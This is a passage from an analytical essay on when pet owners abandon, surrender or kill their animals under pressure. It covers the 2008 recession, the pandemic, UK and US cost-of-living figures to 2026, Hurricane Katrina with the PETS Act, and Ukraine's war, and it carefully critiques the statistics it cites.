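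It is also doubtful that Americans in general became less willing to take on pets. In *Impact of the 2007–2008 United States Economic Crisis on Pet Ownership*, Crespo and Faytong-Haro (2022) concluded that the crisis increased pet ownership. They used a national survey in which people recorded how they had spent the previous day, and counted anyone who had looked after an animal as a pet owner. To estimate what would have happened without the crisis, they used the figures for households with children to project those for households without children. After the crisis, an average of 18% of people in childless households had cared for a pet, compared with a projected 16%.

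This is poor evidence that the crisis caused more people to get pets. People who lose their jobs have more time to walk the dog, so they are more likely to count as owners on this measure even if they have not acquired an animal. Households with children also suffered in the crisis, which makes them an imperfect comparison group. But a rise of this kind would be unlikely if owners were getting rid of their pets in large numbers. Industry surveys cited in the same paper put the number of pet dogs at 77.5 million in 2008 and 89.7 million in 2015. The fall in adoptions at the Anti-Cruelty Society may have been local, or some people may have got their animals elsewhere.

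The claim that old dogs were the main victims therefore depends heavily on one Chicago shelter, with support from vets' reports. It is plausible and fits the increase in owners who mentioned cost, but researchers would need to find the same pattern in other cities before treating it as general.

### Pets that never reached a shelter

Only some of the animals that owners give up go to shelters. *Predictors of successful diversion of cats and dogs*, a study of a rehoming website, cites a survey in which 37% of Americans who had rehomed a pet gave it to a friend or relative and 36% took it to a shelter or rescue group. In a survey during the pandemic, giving dogs to friends or relatives was even more common. If the recession mainly led people to leave their dogs with friends or relatives, those dogs would have stayed alive and in a home, and would not have been counted in shelter figures.

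Shelter figures also leave out animals that die at home or at the vet's, and nobody knows how many owners killed their animals or had them put down during the recession. Nowicki describes a Colorado woman who poisoned and then shot her sick fifteen-year-old dog because she could not afford a vet. The district attorney dropped the case, partly because shooting one's own animals was common and lawful in rural areas. In Minnesota, an owner in poor health had more than eighty horses put down, mostly Shetland ponies, when their feed cost her $2,000 a month. She did not trust anyone else to look after them, much like the Londoner in 1939 who could not bear to think of his cat in other hands.

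Counts of strays are difficult to interpret because some strays are abandoned and others are only lost. After a shelter in Fresno began charging owners $10 to hand in a pet, some may have avoided the fee by claiming they had found the animal in the street. In 2009, shelters near Barcelona took in 197 stray dogs with microchips and returned 146 of them. Only 11 owners refused to take their dogs back. This suggests that most of the dogs with chips were lost, though an owner who planned to abandon a dog would probably not have paid for a chip.

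Abandoned cats are easier to miss than dogs. An estate agent will probably notice a dog in an empty house but not a cat put out in the yard, as a vet pointed out in CatWatch's *Foreclosures*. *Frequency of Lost Dogs and Cats in the United States* (Weiss, Slater and Lord, 2012) reports a 2010 national survey in which owners never recovered 7% of lost dogs and 25% of lost cats. Of the 16 missing cats whose owners gave their income, 11 came from households with incomes under $30,000 a year. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the unclaimed strays from poor districts had owners who wanted them back.

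WellBeing International's *Animal Relinquishment and Pet-owner Resilience* goes further and says there is no evidence that people give up more pets in a downturn, though the old dogs in Chicago are some evidence that they do. The article is probably right that many poor owners try very hard to keep their pets out of shelters. It describes a man in a low-income neighbourhood who had to give up his dog when he moved into public housing. He left it with a friend and cycled over every week to clean up after it. When the friend lost his own home to gentrification, the man found the dog another place to live.

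## Britain and the United States, 2020 to 2026: the pandemic and the rise in living costs

### The surge that shelters expected in 2020

Owners in the United States gave up 20% fewer cats and 24% fewer dogs to animal shelters in 2020 than in 2019, according to data from PetPoint, the most common shelter software in the country. Many shelter workers had expected a surge when Covid-19 arrived in early 2020, because millions of Americans were losing their jobs and some owners feared that a cat or dog could infect them. *Animal Shelters' Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Powell, Houlihan and colleagues, 2021) cites the PetPoint figures as evidence that this surge did not happen.

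Total intake at 1,373 U.S. animal shelters fell by 25%, from 3,489,598 cats and dogs in 2019 to 2,622,682 in 2020, according to *Trends in Intake and Outcome Data From U.S. Animal Shelters* (Rodriguez, Davis and colleagues, 2022). The total had changed by less than 0.1% between 2018 and 2019.

Shelters may have caused much of this fall by trying to keep animals out. The National Animal Care and Control Association advised them to stop accepting pets from owners except in emergencies, and to encourage owners who fell ill to keep their animals at home. Powell and colleagues surveyed 14 shelters in the Northeast, which took in 45% fewer dogs and 29% fewer cats from March to June 2020 than in the same months of 2019. Of the 11 that described their policies, seven had made changes to hold fewer animals. One of the 14 accepted only emergencies and told other owners to find new homes for their pets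 themselves. That shelter also received more requests to put pets down, because owners were struggling to see a vet. Some of the animals that owners would otherwise have given to shelters therefore probably went to friends or died.

Two other sources don't depend on whether shelters were open. A study of an Israeli pet adoption website, cited by Powell and colleagues, found that the rate at which owners gave up pets stayed stable during the lockdown and in the months afterwards. *Investigating the Reasons behind Companion Animal Relinquishment* (Kisley, Chung and Levitt, 2024) describes an online survey of 3,945 owners in several countries. Of these owners, 21 had given up an animal by early 2021 and another 168 had considered it. The survey suggests that far more owners considered giving up a pet than did so, though people who had given one up may have avoided taking part.

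The pandemic also made keeping a pet easier in some ways. People who stayed at home had more time to walk the dog and needed its company more. Applebaum, Loney and colleagues (2024) note in *Housing-related companion animal relinquishment across 21 animal shelters in the United States* that the US federal government restricted evictions from September 2020 to October 2021. Because of these restrictions, 2020 is a poor year for studying what owners do when they lose their homes.

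By 2023, shelter intake had not risen well above its pre-pandemic level, as it should have if shelters had merely delayed the surge by closing their doors. Shelter Animals Count's *2024 Mid-Year Report* (2024), from the national database of shelter statistics, estimates that 3,118,000 cats and dogs entered shelters from the public in the first half of 2024. That was 155,000 fewer than in the same period of 2023 and 184,000 fewer than in the same period of 2019, so the 2023 figure was about 1% below the 2019 figure.

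### More reports in Britain, fewer animals in American shelters

Since 2022 most warnings have been about the cost of living. In Britain the most widely quoted figures come from the RSPCA, which counts calls from the public to its emergency line in England and Wales. Webb's *Winter warning issued over soaring animal abandonments* (2025) reports a 23% rise in abandonment calls. In the United States, the ASPCA's *Shelter Animals Count Releases 2025 Annual Data Report* (2026) reports a small fall in community intakes, which are animals that come from the public rather than from another shelter.

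| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment reports, England and Wales, January to October | 19,727 | 24,270 | +23% |
| Neglect reports, England and Wales, full year | 67,287 | 84,948 | +26% |
| Community intakes of cats and dogs, United States | about 5.9 million | 5.8 million | −2% |
| Adoptions of cats and dogs, United States | about 4.2 million | 4.2 million | +0.7% |

These figures can all be correct because they measure different things. The number of reports can differ from the number of abandoned animals, since three shoppers may report the same dog tied up outside a supermarket, one caller may report a box of six kittens, and another may mistake a neighbour's cat for an abandoned one. Newspapers often ignore this difference. IBTimes UK's *High Cost of Pet Care Drives Brits to Abandon More Than 24,000* (2025) presented the reports as 24,000 dogs and cats "in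 the UK", although they covered all kinds of animals and only England and Wales.

The RSPCA also tends to publish its figures when it is asking for money. It released the abandonment figures on 20 November 2025, the day it launched its winter appeal. Two weeks later it announced that neglect reports had risen 30% to more than 73,000 by the end of October, and that it feared an even worse winter (Webb (2025), in *Animals ‘starving’ amid record neglect reports, RSPCA warns*). The charity used the full-year total in its next winter appeal. OnTheWight's *RSPCA neglect reports rise 26%* (2026) gives that total as 84,948, up from 67,287 in 2024. Subtracting the reports made by the end of October leaves about 12,000 for November and December 2025 and about 11,000 for the same months of 2024, so the increase shrank to less than 10% in the period when the charity expected it to grow.

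Full shelters could push the British and American figures in opposite directions. In December 2024 an RSPCA spokesperson said its centres were "absolutely full" and that it was paying for private boarding (Dowd, 2024, *Animal neglect and abandonment is soaring, and it's worse at Christmas time*). If a full shelter turns an owner away, the owner may leave the cat on its doorstep, which adds a call to the RSPCA's count. American shelters are crowded too. In the first half of 2024, 322,000 more animals entered them than left, and the ASPCA says pets stayed longer in 2025. Community intakes may therefore have fallen by 2% partly because shelters had no room. But those intakes include strays, so if many owners who were turned away had dumped their pets, some of those animals would have entered shelters as strays.

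The difference between the two countries may also be real, since their rents, vets' fees and shelter systems differ. The increase varied even within the RSPCA's territory. In Wales, abandonment reports rose 12.5%, from 1,241 to 1,396, about half the overall increase (Gregory, 2025).

The RSPCA received about 29,000 abandonment reports in 2025, assuming that November and December saw the same growth as the rest of the year. Based on a YouGov survey for the PDSA, roughly 23 million adults in England and Wales have a pet, so there was about one report for every 800 owners. Some abandonments go unreported, but even if the true number were five times as high, more than 99% of owners would not have abandoned a pet that year.

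### Reconciling the RSPCA's totals

The RSPCA's descriptions of its 2024 abandonment figures appear to conflict. One of its appeal pages, using data up to December 2024, cited one abandonment report every ten minutes (RSPCA). Over a 24-hour day, that would come to nearly 53,000 reports a year, but Webb gives 23,564 for 2024. A later version of the appeal specifies a 12-hour day (RSPCA), which reduces the total to about 26,000. Webb's figure works out at one report every 11 minutes of a 12-hour day, so the charity seems to have rounded in its own favour.

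The monthly figures also support a total of 23,564 for 2024. Webb (2025), in *Charity praises veterinary support amid new abandonment surge*, reports 1,802 abandonments for December 2024. Subtracting these and the 19,727 reports up to October from the total leaves 2,035 for November, close to the monthly average. The appeal page also gives a figure of 241 calls a day about abandonment and neglect together, which is within 3% of the daily average implied by the two annual totals.

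Comparisons over a longer period are much less reliable. In 2022 the RSPCA said it had received more than 100 abandonment reports a day in 2021, or at least 36,500 that year, and that the number was still rising, according to MRCVSonline's *RSPCA reveals shocking number of abandonment calls*. Yet in November 2025, with about 80 reports a day, the charity said abandonment was at its highest level for at least five years. The two statements cannot both be true of the same measure. The RSPCA has probably changed what it counts as an abandonment, and any claim about a trend since 2021 needs to account for this.

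Even the rise between 2024 and 2025 may be partly due to a change in how people report animals or how staff record them. In 2024 the RSPCA introduced an online system for advising the public (RSPCA's *Facts and figures*). The following year, its reports of healthy stray cats and kittens rose by 190%, according to Vet Times' *RSPCA issues cat crisis warning* (2026). The number of stray cats is very unlikely to have nearly tripled in a year. A healthy cat with no obvious owner could be recorded as either stray or abandoned, so whatever inflated the count of strays may also have inflated the count of abandoned animals.

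### Figures from 2026

British charities were still reporting increases in late 2026. *Pets suffer from cost-of-living increase* (Wyatt, 2026) reports that Bath Cats and Dogs Home took in 24% more dogs from September to November than in the same months of 2025. This figure counts animals rather than calls, but it covers only one rescue home. Wyatt also repeats an RSPCA claim that abandonment has risen by 51% in three years. If that compares 2025 with 2022, the 2022 total was only about 19,000, about half the number the charity had said it received in 2021.

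In October the RSPCA had a record number of cats in its care (Price (2026), in *Cat crisis*). Slower rehoming probably explains part of this. The charity told Vet Times that fewer people wanted to adopt, that some preferred pedigree cats, and that animals involved in court cases could stay in its centres for long periods. It also logged over 6,300 incidents involving cats between May and mid-July. In 2025 it logged 37,392 between May and September, about 7,500 a month, so the new figure is not evidence of a further increase.

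In the United States, Prakash reported for NPR in August 2026 that higher prices were also making it more expensive to move animals between shelters, which is how many of them find homes (*People are giving up their pets due to costs*). New York's city shelters took in 1,611 animals in July, and owners had handed in 523 of them, just under a third (Animal Care Centers of NYC, *Shelter Animals Count Data*, 2026). Most of the rest were strays.

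Shelters can also overflow for reasons largely unrelated to living costs. In June the city shelter in Dallas announced that it was far beyond capacity, but it had taken in animals from three large cruelty cases that week (Dallas Animal Services, 2026).

### Owners who cut back on themselves

Most owners who are short of money seem to economise elsewhere before giving up a pet. PDSA's *Charity warns* (2026) reports results from the YouGov survey of 4,440 British adults in early 2026. One pet owner in ten had cut back on their own food, heating and essential travel to afford the animal, and nearly one in ten had gone into debt for it. The cost had also led 11% to delay a visit to the vet, so pets bore some of the hardship even when their owners kept them.

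The PDSA published the survey to raise money, and people may exaggerate their sacrifices. The survey also left out anyone who had already given up their only pet. But one owner in ten is about 2.6 million people, or around 90 for every abandonment report in 2025. Even if most of them exaggerated, the survey is evidence against Carruthers's view that attachment to pets breaks down under fairly modest hardship.

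### How often housing is the reason

Applebaum and colleagues studied 21 shelters in 15 states from November 2019 to December 2023. Staff had recorded a housing problem as the reason for 28,424 of 1,021,204 intakes, or 2.8%. The abstract incorrectly gives this share as 14%. The paper's chart of dogs' weights points to a share similar to 2.8%, with 11,400 housing cases among 344,209 dogs, or 3.3%.

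Housing problems clearly did not account for 14% of the animals that entered these shelters. The paper's conclusion instead calls the 14% a share of relinquishments, which could be right if owners handed in about 203,000 of the animals, a fifth of the total, and the rest were mostly strays and transfers.

The true share could be higher than 3%, because staff recorded only one reason for each animal, and some shelters may have listed "behaviour" when a dog's barking had annoyed the landlord. More than half of the housing cases had no further detail. Rules against pets, such as limits on breed or size, accounted for 27%, and the loss of a home for only 5%.

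Surrenders by owners who had lost their homes became more common over the four years, while those due to pet rules and disputes with landlords became less common. The increase is consistent with the end of the eviction ban in 2021. The total number of housing-related surrenders showed no significant trend, although rents had risen sharply. About 95% of these animals left the shelter alive, most of them to new owners. Pit bull types were at greater risk, and 13% of them died.

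### Vets' bills and income

Owners who give up pets cite money less often than headlines suggest. Kisley and colleagues examined a random sample of 2,836 relinquishments from 2018 to 2023 at a Colorado humane society that accepts all animals. Shelter staff had recorded more than 80% of cases under "personal reasons", so the researchers had four people read each owner's explanation and sort it into one of 13 categories. Behaviour was the most common reason at 28%, followed by housing or moving at 18% and being unable to care for the animal at 16%. Only 6% of owners gave money as their first reason.

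The share of owners who cited money or housing did not change significantly over the six years. This is weak evidence that living costs had no effect. The researchers had only about 470 records a year and corrected for multiple comparisons, so the share citing money could have risen from 6% to 10% without their test detecting it. Total relinquishments at the shelter were also rising, so even a constant share would mean more pets given up over money.

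The share of owners who said they were unable to care for the animal, mostly for lack of time or energy, did rise, from 11% in 2019 to 20% in 2023. Kisley and colleagues suggest that this was because people were returning to offices, but they have no direct evidence. Some of these owners may have been working longer hours to pay their bills, in which case money was part of the reason even though they did not mention it.

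Rah and Choi (2023), in *Are Veterinary Costs and Socioeconomic Status Risk Factors for Companion Animal Relinquishment*, compared 128 districts of South Korea instead of asking owners. Public shelters there almost never accept pets from their owners, so people who want to get rid of a dog may have to pay a private shelter or dump it. Rah and Choi tried to predict the number of abandoned or lost animals in each district from vets' fees, unemployment and taxes. Five such measures together explained about 39% of the variation between districts in both 2020 and 2021. Vets' fees alone explained only about 10%.

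Rah and Choi's result is poor evidence that high fees cause abandonment, because they used raw numbers of animals and of people on unemployment benefit. A district with more people would tend to have more of both, even if its pet owners were no poorer.

The results for the fees themselves are also odd. In the 2020 figures, districts where an X-ray cost about 9,500 won (roughly $7) more had 23% more abandoned or lost animals, if the other measures were equal, but those where the standard dog vaccination cost 3,700 won more had 16% fewer. It seems unlikely that $7 on an X-ray would lead so many people to abandon their dogs. X-ray prices are probably related to something else about these districts, such as how urban they are.

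### What help for owners has achieved

Charities and shelters have tried to keep pets with their owners by giving out food, offering low-cost vet care and campaigning for landlords to accept pets. The RSPCA supplied more than 600,000 free pet meals in 2025 (RSPCA's *Trustees' Annual Report and Accounts*). At two meals a day, that would feed about 800 pets for a year, or many more for a few weeks. The PDSA treated over 422,000 pets in a year at its free and low-cost hospitals. These figures don't measure how many owners would have given up their animals without this help.

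Cheap treatment has the most obvious benefit, because a sick animal gets medicine its owner could not have afforded, even if the owner would have kept the animal without it. It may also prevent owners from giving up their pets. Rah and Choi cite a survey of people giving up dogs at a shelter in a poor part of Los Angeles. More than three-quarters mentioned cost, and when asked what could have kept the dog at home, they most often chose low-cost vet care. Over 80% did not know of any service that could help them. But people's answers, especially at a shelter counter, are not a reliable guide to what would have changed their minds.

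Very few researchers have tested such help directly. Kisley and colleagues mention a study in which owners who sought advice about a pet's behaviour after adopting it were less likely to give it up, but they point out that these owners may have been more committed to begin with. A shelter could test this fairly cheaply by offering vet vouchers to a random half of the owners who call about giving up a pet, then checking a year later how many in each group still had their pets.

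In October 2026 the RSPCA asked the British government to do more for pet owners in its budget. *RSPCA calls for more government support for pet owners in the budget* (Norbury, 2026) reports that the charity cited research putting the cost to society of illegal harm to animals at £830 million to £991 million a year. The estimate doesn't show how far support for owners would reduce that harm.

The case for changing housing rules is somewhat stronger, because a ban on pets can force owners to give up animals they want to keep and can afford. Applebaum and colleagues cite research showing that only 7 to 9% of American rental homes are free of major restrictions on pets. They suggest that more relaxed rules may explain why fewer owners in their study gave up animals because of pet restrictions. Denver, for instance, repealed its breed-specific law in 2021. But shelter staff may also have started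 recording reasons differently. The researchers had agreed to publish only combined figures for the 21 shelters, so they could not compare cities that relaxed their rules with cities that kept them.

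## New Orleans 2005 and Ukraine since 2022: owners who would not leave their animals

Some owners risked their lives for their pets when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005 and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Others in both places left their animals behind, often because the people running the evacuations would not take a dog or a cat.

### How many people stayed for a pet

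In October 2005 a Florida vet told The Spokesman-Review that her sister Louise had stayed in Katrina's path with her two dogs, Bosco and Luke, although she was having chemotherapy and her immune system was badly weakened. The flood drove her up to the second storey. WGCU News (2025) reports many stories of people on rooftops who refused helicopter rescue because they could not bring their pets.

WGCU News adds that nearly half of the people who did not evacuate stayed because of a pet. This misreads a survey that the pollster Harris Interactive conducted for the Fritz Institute (2006), which works on disaster relief. Harris interviewed 1,089 adults who had been living in Louisiana, Mississippi or Alabama when the storm hit, and 42% had stayed behind. Of those who stayed, 28% lacked the means to leave and 32% had chosen to stay for other reasons. The well-known figure of 44% is the share of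 this last group who said they had not wanted to leave a pet. That is about 14% of everyone who stayed and 6% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 60 people. Respondents could give several reasons, and 82% of those who chose to stay said they had not wanted to leave their homes.

The 14% may be too low. Most of the people who lacked the means to leave said they had nowhere to go, and some of them may have had nowhere that would accept a dog. But even adding all of them would bring the share to only about a third. Heath and Linnabary (2015), in *Challenges of Managing Animals in Disasters in the U.S.*, attribute 20 to 30% of failures to evacuate to pets. *Human and Pet-related Risk Factors for Household Evacuation Failure*, a survey after a 1997 flood in California, found that households with more pets were more likely to stay, partly for practical reasons such as not having a carrier for the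 cat.

Opinion polls produced much larger numbers. Zogby International's *Americans* (2005) describes a poll of 3,185 adults about two weeks after the storm, in which 61% of pet owners said they would probably refuse to evacuate without their animals. But 24% of people without pets gave the same answer. They cannot have been predicting their own behaviour, and many of the owners were probably expressing sympathy too.

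WGCU News gives an estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 people did not evacuate. If the survey's 14% applies to all of them, a pet was a reason for 21,000 to 28,000 people to stay. Nearly 1,400 people died in the hurricane, and nobody knows how many of them had stayed for an animal.

### Rescuers who refused animals

Many owners had to choose between their own safety and their pet's because of other people's rules. According to PBS's *How did Katrina change how we evacuate pets from disaster?* (2015), most state and federal rescue organisations had no formal policy on evacuating animals. Zogby International, however, refers to American Red Cross and Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) policies that excluded pets. Both could be right if the agencies barred animals from their shelters and vehicles and had no plan for where else the animals should go.

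Some residents had taken their pets to the Superdome, a stadium the city was using as a refuge. They could not take the animals with them when they left on public transport, according to *Pet Loss in an Urban Firestorm*, a study of a later fire in Colorado. Press reports described National Guardsmen turning dogs and cats loose while their owners watched. One of the most famous images of the disaster shows a police officer pulling a small white dog called Snowball out of a boy's arms. The article *Unnatural Pet-Keeping* describes rescuers who pushed pets out of boats or threatened people with guns to make them leave their animals.

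These owners had not given up their pets willingly. *Pet Loss in an Urban Firestorm* notes that people with lower incomes were more likely to leave animals behind after Katrina, but disputes that this shows a weak bond. Families without a car could not drive their pets out themselves and had to accept the evacuation buses' rules on animals.

The storm stranded as many as 50,000 pets, according to Zogby International. Vets, charities and other volunteers rescued nearly 10,000 animals, dvm360 reports. Some of the rest must have survived or found their way home unrecorded, so the number of deaths is unknown. The CDC, the federal public health agency, sent vets to help and reported that many cats, including household pets, had become half-wild after months of fending for themselves.

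Heath and Linnabary doubt that most animals at disaster sites are lost pets. They advise planners to assume that an animal without an identifiable owner is a stray, part of a surplus so large that American shelters were killing 1.2 to 1.4 million unwanted cats and dogs a year. They propose this assumption to make communities deal with their strays in ordinary years. They did not base it on a count in New Orleans, where thousands of owners had just lost their animals.

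### What the PETS Act requires

In the Zogby poll, 57% of people said official rescue plans should include pets, and 28% disagreed. The Horse's *Congress Passes Pets Evacuation and Transportation Standards Act* reports that in May 2006 the House passed a bill to do this by 349 votes to 24, and that the Senate approved its own version unanimously. The legislation became law that October.

The U.S. Congress's *Pets Evacuation and Transportation Standards Act of 2006*, or PETS Act, requires the head of FEMA to ensure that state and local emergency plans "take into account the needs of individuals with household pets and service animals". According to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *The PETS Act*, states, cities and counties must do this to receive federal money for their disaster plans. The Act also allows FEMA to help pay for emergency shelters that admit people with their pets. It adds rescue,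 care and shelter for people with pets, and for the pets themselves, to the essential help that the government can provide after a disaster.

The Act doesn't require rescue boats to take dogs, or shelters and hotels to admit them. A county could comply with a plan that sends pets to a building miles from their owners. Owners can't sue under the Act if rescuers turn their animals away, and it doesn't define "household pet". It also omits farm animals, yet Heath and Linnabary report that most of the animal projects FEMA funded in the following years supported agriculture. Livestock apparently attracted more funding than pets because of their value to state economies.

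There is little evidence that the Act changed what owners do. When Hurricane Gustav threatened the Gulf Coast in September 2008, more than 1,000 pets went into temporary housing. Hurricane Ike struck the same month. Faunalytics' *Dimensions Of The Human-Animal Bond And Evacuation Decisions* reports that a study of Ike found the Act had no effect on owners' decisions to evacuate. The Act was then less than two years old, so many counties may not yet have changed their plans.

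The results from Hurricane Irene in 2011 are more encouraging but come from a small sample. *Pet Ownership and Evacuation Prior to Hurricane Irene* found that pet owners were not significantly more likely to stay than other people. But 20 of the roughly 39 owners who did stay said that pet-related problems, such as having nowhere to take the animal, had greatly influenced them. More of them, 26, wanted to watch over their property, and 23 thought the hurricane posed no threat. *Understanding vulnerability to flood-induced disasters*, a review of flood research, still finds lower evacuation rates among American households with pets. It cites a study in which 20% of people who refused to leave gave pets as their main reason. The law has therefore not solved the problem, though the figures might have been worse without it.

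### Crossing the border with a cat

Ukraine had about 5.5 million cats and 750,000 dogs before the invasion, according to the University of Melbourne's *Animals in Times of War*. In the first weeks, the European Commission advised EU countries to relax their import rules for refugees' pets. A Humane Society International official told Michigan Public (2022) that this was one of the biggest reasons so many animals crossed. The Independent reported that border officers at first let pets through without papers and in any number, though aid volunteers said limits followed.

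*Vector-borne parasites in dogs from Ukraine translocated to Poland following Russian invasion* describes the simplified procedure Poland introduced for animals arriving from Ukraine. Officials made sure that dogs, cats and ferrets had a rabies vaccination and a microchip, and recorded where each animal was going. They did not try to control other diseases because the traffic was so heavy. British inspectors killed many of the Dunkirk dogs in 1940 because of the risk of rabies, but vaccines and microchips allowed Poland to let refugees' animals in.

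Newspapers printed many pictures of refugees with pets. Harding (2022), in *Remembering the Great British Pet Massacre*, called the sight uplifting and contrasted it with London in 1939. The pictures are good evidence that some people took a cat when they could carry little else. The UN's development agency describes one woman, Hanna, who got her family out with 12 dogs, six cats and almost no belongings (UNDP's *‘Stitching new life’*).

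But a photographer at a border crossing sees only the animals that got there. Ukraine had about 15 cats and dogs for every 100 people, so the 6.6 million refugees registered across Europe in 2022 would have brought about a million if they had taken all their pets. Nobody seems to have counted how many crossed, and the pictures would look much the same if only 100,000 had. Even then, the other 900,000 would not all have been abandoned. Most of the refugees who settled in Poland were women and children, and many cats presumably stayed at home with husbands or grandparents.

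### Leaving the front line

People leaving the front line today often find it harder to take an animal than those who crossed the border in 2022. REACH's *Profiles and vulnerabilities of people displaced through their own means* (2026) draws on interviews from March and April 2026 with 27 people who had left dangerous or occupied areas without official transport, and with 17 officials and aid workers. Organised evacuation limits what people can bring, and one participant expected to be allowed "just two bags". Being able to take property, livestock and pets was among the strongest reasons for travelling independently, as 72% of evacuees do.

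REACH's sample is small and includes nobody who stayed behind, so it cannot show how many people remain at the front because of an animal. Interviewees most often mentioned homes when explaining why people hesitate to leave, as had the people who chose to stay on the Gulf Coast. But some people do stay for animals. In November 2026 volunteers evacuated a 70-year-old man who had remained in Kramatorsk to look after 600 pigeons, and took the pigeons too (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian volunteers evacuate 70-year-old man and 600 pigeons from war-torn Kramatorsk* (2026)).

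In Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Dogs of war* (2025), a woman named Yulia says that evacuation vehicles near the fighting hold four or five civilians at best, and that a large dog may take somebody's seat. She adds that people who did bring a big dog often had to hand it to a shelter because they couldn't find anywhere to live with it. Volunteers who go back for animals run the same risks as those who evacuate people. UNITED24 Media's *Canadian Volunteer Who Saved Hundreds of Animals Killed by Russian FPV Drone* reports that a Russian drone killed an animal rescue volunteer, the Canadian Jesse Adams, during an animal evacuation in the Donetsk region.

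### The animals left behind

BBC's *'Animals are traumatised too'* says that owners fleeing the front abandoned "countless" pets, and that other animals are struggling because their owners have been killed. The charity FOUR PAWS says people also had to leave animals in shelters. Its 2022 survey of 670 people found that over 150,000 cats and dogs needed aid and that abandonment was one of the biggest problems (Eurogroup for Animals' *New data reveals over 150,000 cats and dogs need humanitarian aid* (2022)). That figure is four years old, and because it counts animals in need, it may include strays from before the war and pets still living with owners who could not feed them.

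There seems to be no reliable newer count of strays near the front, and counting them would be dangerous. *Dogs of War*, a biological study of free-ranging dogs in nine regions, had to rely on soldiers to measure the front-line animals.

A rescue from Oleshky, a Russian-occupied town on the Dnipro, suggests that some owners who lose their animals still want them. In November 2026 UNN's *24 животных из оккупированных Олешек вернулись к своим хозяевам* (2026) reported that a mission had brought out 105 animals, and that 24 had already gone back to their owners after treatment. Some of the others may have had no living owner, and some may still have been in treatment.

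*Beyond the battlefield* (Yustyniuk, Galaburda and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent study, surveyed 119 Ukrainian veterinary professionals. About three-quarters said that owners who put their animals' needs first despite hardship were helping to protect animal welfare. One vet treated a starving cat whose owners had lost their home and jobs in Irpin, near Kyiv. The owners could not afford enough food for themselves and were feeding the cat porridge. But 58% of respondents said the growing number of stray or abandoned animals was making animal welfare worse, and a third had received more requests for euthanasia.

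These answers are compatible, because vets mostly see animals whose owners have kept them and see abandoned animals only as strays. The respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, and they were comparing the present with their memories of life before 2022. An increase in requests for euthanasia is also a poor measure of affection, since some of the animals were very ill. One family in the Lviv region had cared for a disabled dog for years and had it put down when they could no longer carry it to a bomb shelter and thought they might have to leave the country.

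Some requests resembled those in London in 1939. A vet in Sumy, close to the Russian border, wrote, "Euthanasia of a healthy animal because the owners are leaving. We refuse." Another had refused an elderly woman's request to kill a healthy young animal she could not afford to feed. A refusal takes away the easiest way to have an animal killed, but it may not save the animal, because the owner might still turn it loose.

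### What differed from London in 1939

Londoners killed their pets before any bombs fell, while the people on the roofs of New Orleans could see the water. Perhaps owners find it easier to give up an animal to a danger they imagine than to one in front of them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because many people in New Orleans also made their decision before the hurricane arrived, and they chose to stay with their pets. They probably imagined a different danger, since a hurricane passes in a day or two, whereas Londoners expected gas, hunger and years of war.

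Public shelters in both London and New Orleans turned pets away, and neither city had much of a plan for them, so the authorities' rules don't explain the contrast between the two either. Rules mattered more in Ukraine. A refugee who reached Poland with a cat could bring it in, and charities in cities such as Berlin offered pet food and vets. Londoners leaving for a stranger's house in the country had much less reason to expect a place for their cat.

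People had also come to regard pets differently. Many Londoners in 1939 saw a pet as a wartime luxury, and charities killed healthy animals on request. After Katrina, a majority of Americans wanted the state to plan for pets, and Ukrainian vets in 2026 were refusing to kill healthy ones. This change in attitude is probably the most important difference, but it's hard to prove. Nobody polled Londoners on the question in 1939, and most of them did not have their pets killed. The United States and Ukraine also differ from Britain in their housing and in the wars or disasters they faced, so the passage of time may explain less of the contrast than it seems to.

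### How affection became a rule

No official had a duty to help Louise's dogs in the flood, so their safety depended on her surviving and caring about them. The PETS Act made animals slightly less dependent on their owners. Emergency planners must now include dogs in their plans whether or not they like them, and a shelter that admits pets will take in a cat even if its family is only mildly fond of it. The Act also lists the animals themselves among those the government can help, so rescuers can use public money to help a dog whose owner is dead or missing.

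The law came about partly because owners' affection had become a problem for people who did not share it. A helicopter crew that left a dog on a roof might have to leave its owner there too, so even an official concerned only with human lives had a reason to make room for the dog. Carruthers holds that attachment to pets is rarely deep enough to force the state to give way. In the Fritz Institute's survey, only about 6% of people had stayed at least partly for a pet, which supports the claim that such deep attachment is rare. Yet the state did give way, without anyone taking up arms, because a small minority who will not leave can greatly complicate a rescue, and a much larger number of voters sympathised with them. The concession also cost little, which made it easier for Congress to grant.

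Most of the PETS Act fits Carruthers's idea of an indirect duty. Planners must consider the needs of "individuals with household pets", not those of the pets. The provision for helping the animals themselves goes further, but it only permits help and gives no animal a claim to it. Regan's worry about creatures that few people care for also applies. Nobody refused rescue for the sake of laboratory animals, and the Act does not mention them.

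The rule has limits even for pets. It leaves an owner free to drive away without the dog, and Congress could repeal it if the public stopped caring. But repeal would take a vote in both houses, so the protection should outlast a bad week or a change of mood, which one household's affection may not. The relaxed border rules of 2022 were easier to withdraw because officials had granted them as temporary emergency exceptions.

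## What made affection give way and what made it hold

Londoners killed healthy pets in 1939 before facing any shortages, while most Spanish owners kept theirs through years of mass unemployment. Hardship alone therefore cannot explain when affection stops owners from killing or abandoning their pets.

| Case | Pressure | Cost of keeping the animal | Another home | Official signals | Who decided | Result |
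|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 1939 | Anticipated | Low for owners who stayed, high for those leaving | Few places | Mixed | Owners | About a quarter of cats and dogs killed |
| Britain, 1940–45 | Actual | Moderate | Seldom needed | Tolerant of pets | Owners | Most pets kept |
| Paris, 1870–71 | Actual | High | None outside the city | Open sale of cat and dog meat | Owners, butchers, people who caught strays | Many eaten, number unknown |
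| Leningrad, 1941–42 | Actual | The owner's own survival | None | None known | Owners and hungry strangers | Few survivors likely |
| Germany, 1942 | Actual | Arrest or deportation | Forbidden | Order to give up pets | The state | Few exemptions |
| Japan, 1943–45 | Actual | Neighbours' anger | Little use, since most pets were at risk | Quotas and patriotic appeals | Officials and neighbours | In Hokkaido, about 40% of counted dogs and 29% of cats killed |
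| United States, 2008–10 | Actual | Moderate, high for sick animals | Friends, relatives, shelters | None | Owners | Small effects, mainly on old dogs |
| Spain, 2008–13 | Actual | Moderate | Friends, relatives, shelters | Some bans on shelter killing | Owners | Shelter admission rate down by a fifth |
| United States, 2020 | Both | Moderate | Friends and relatives | Advice to keep pets at home | Owners and shelters | Fewer pets given up to shelters |
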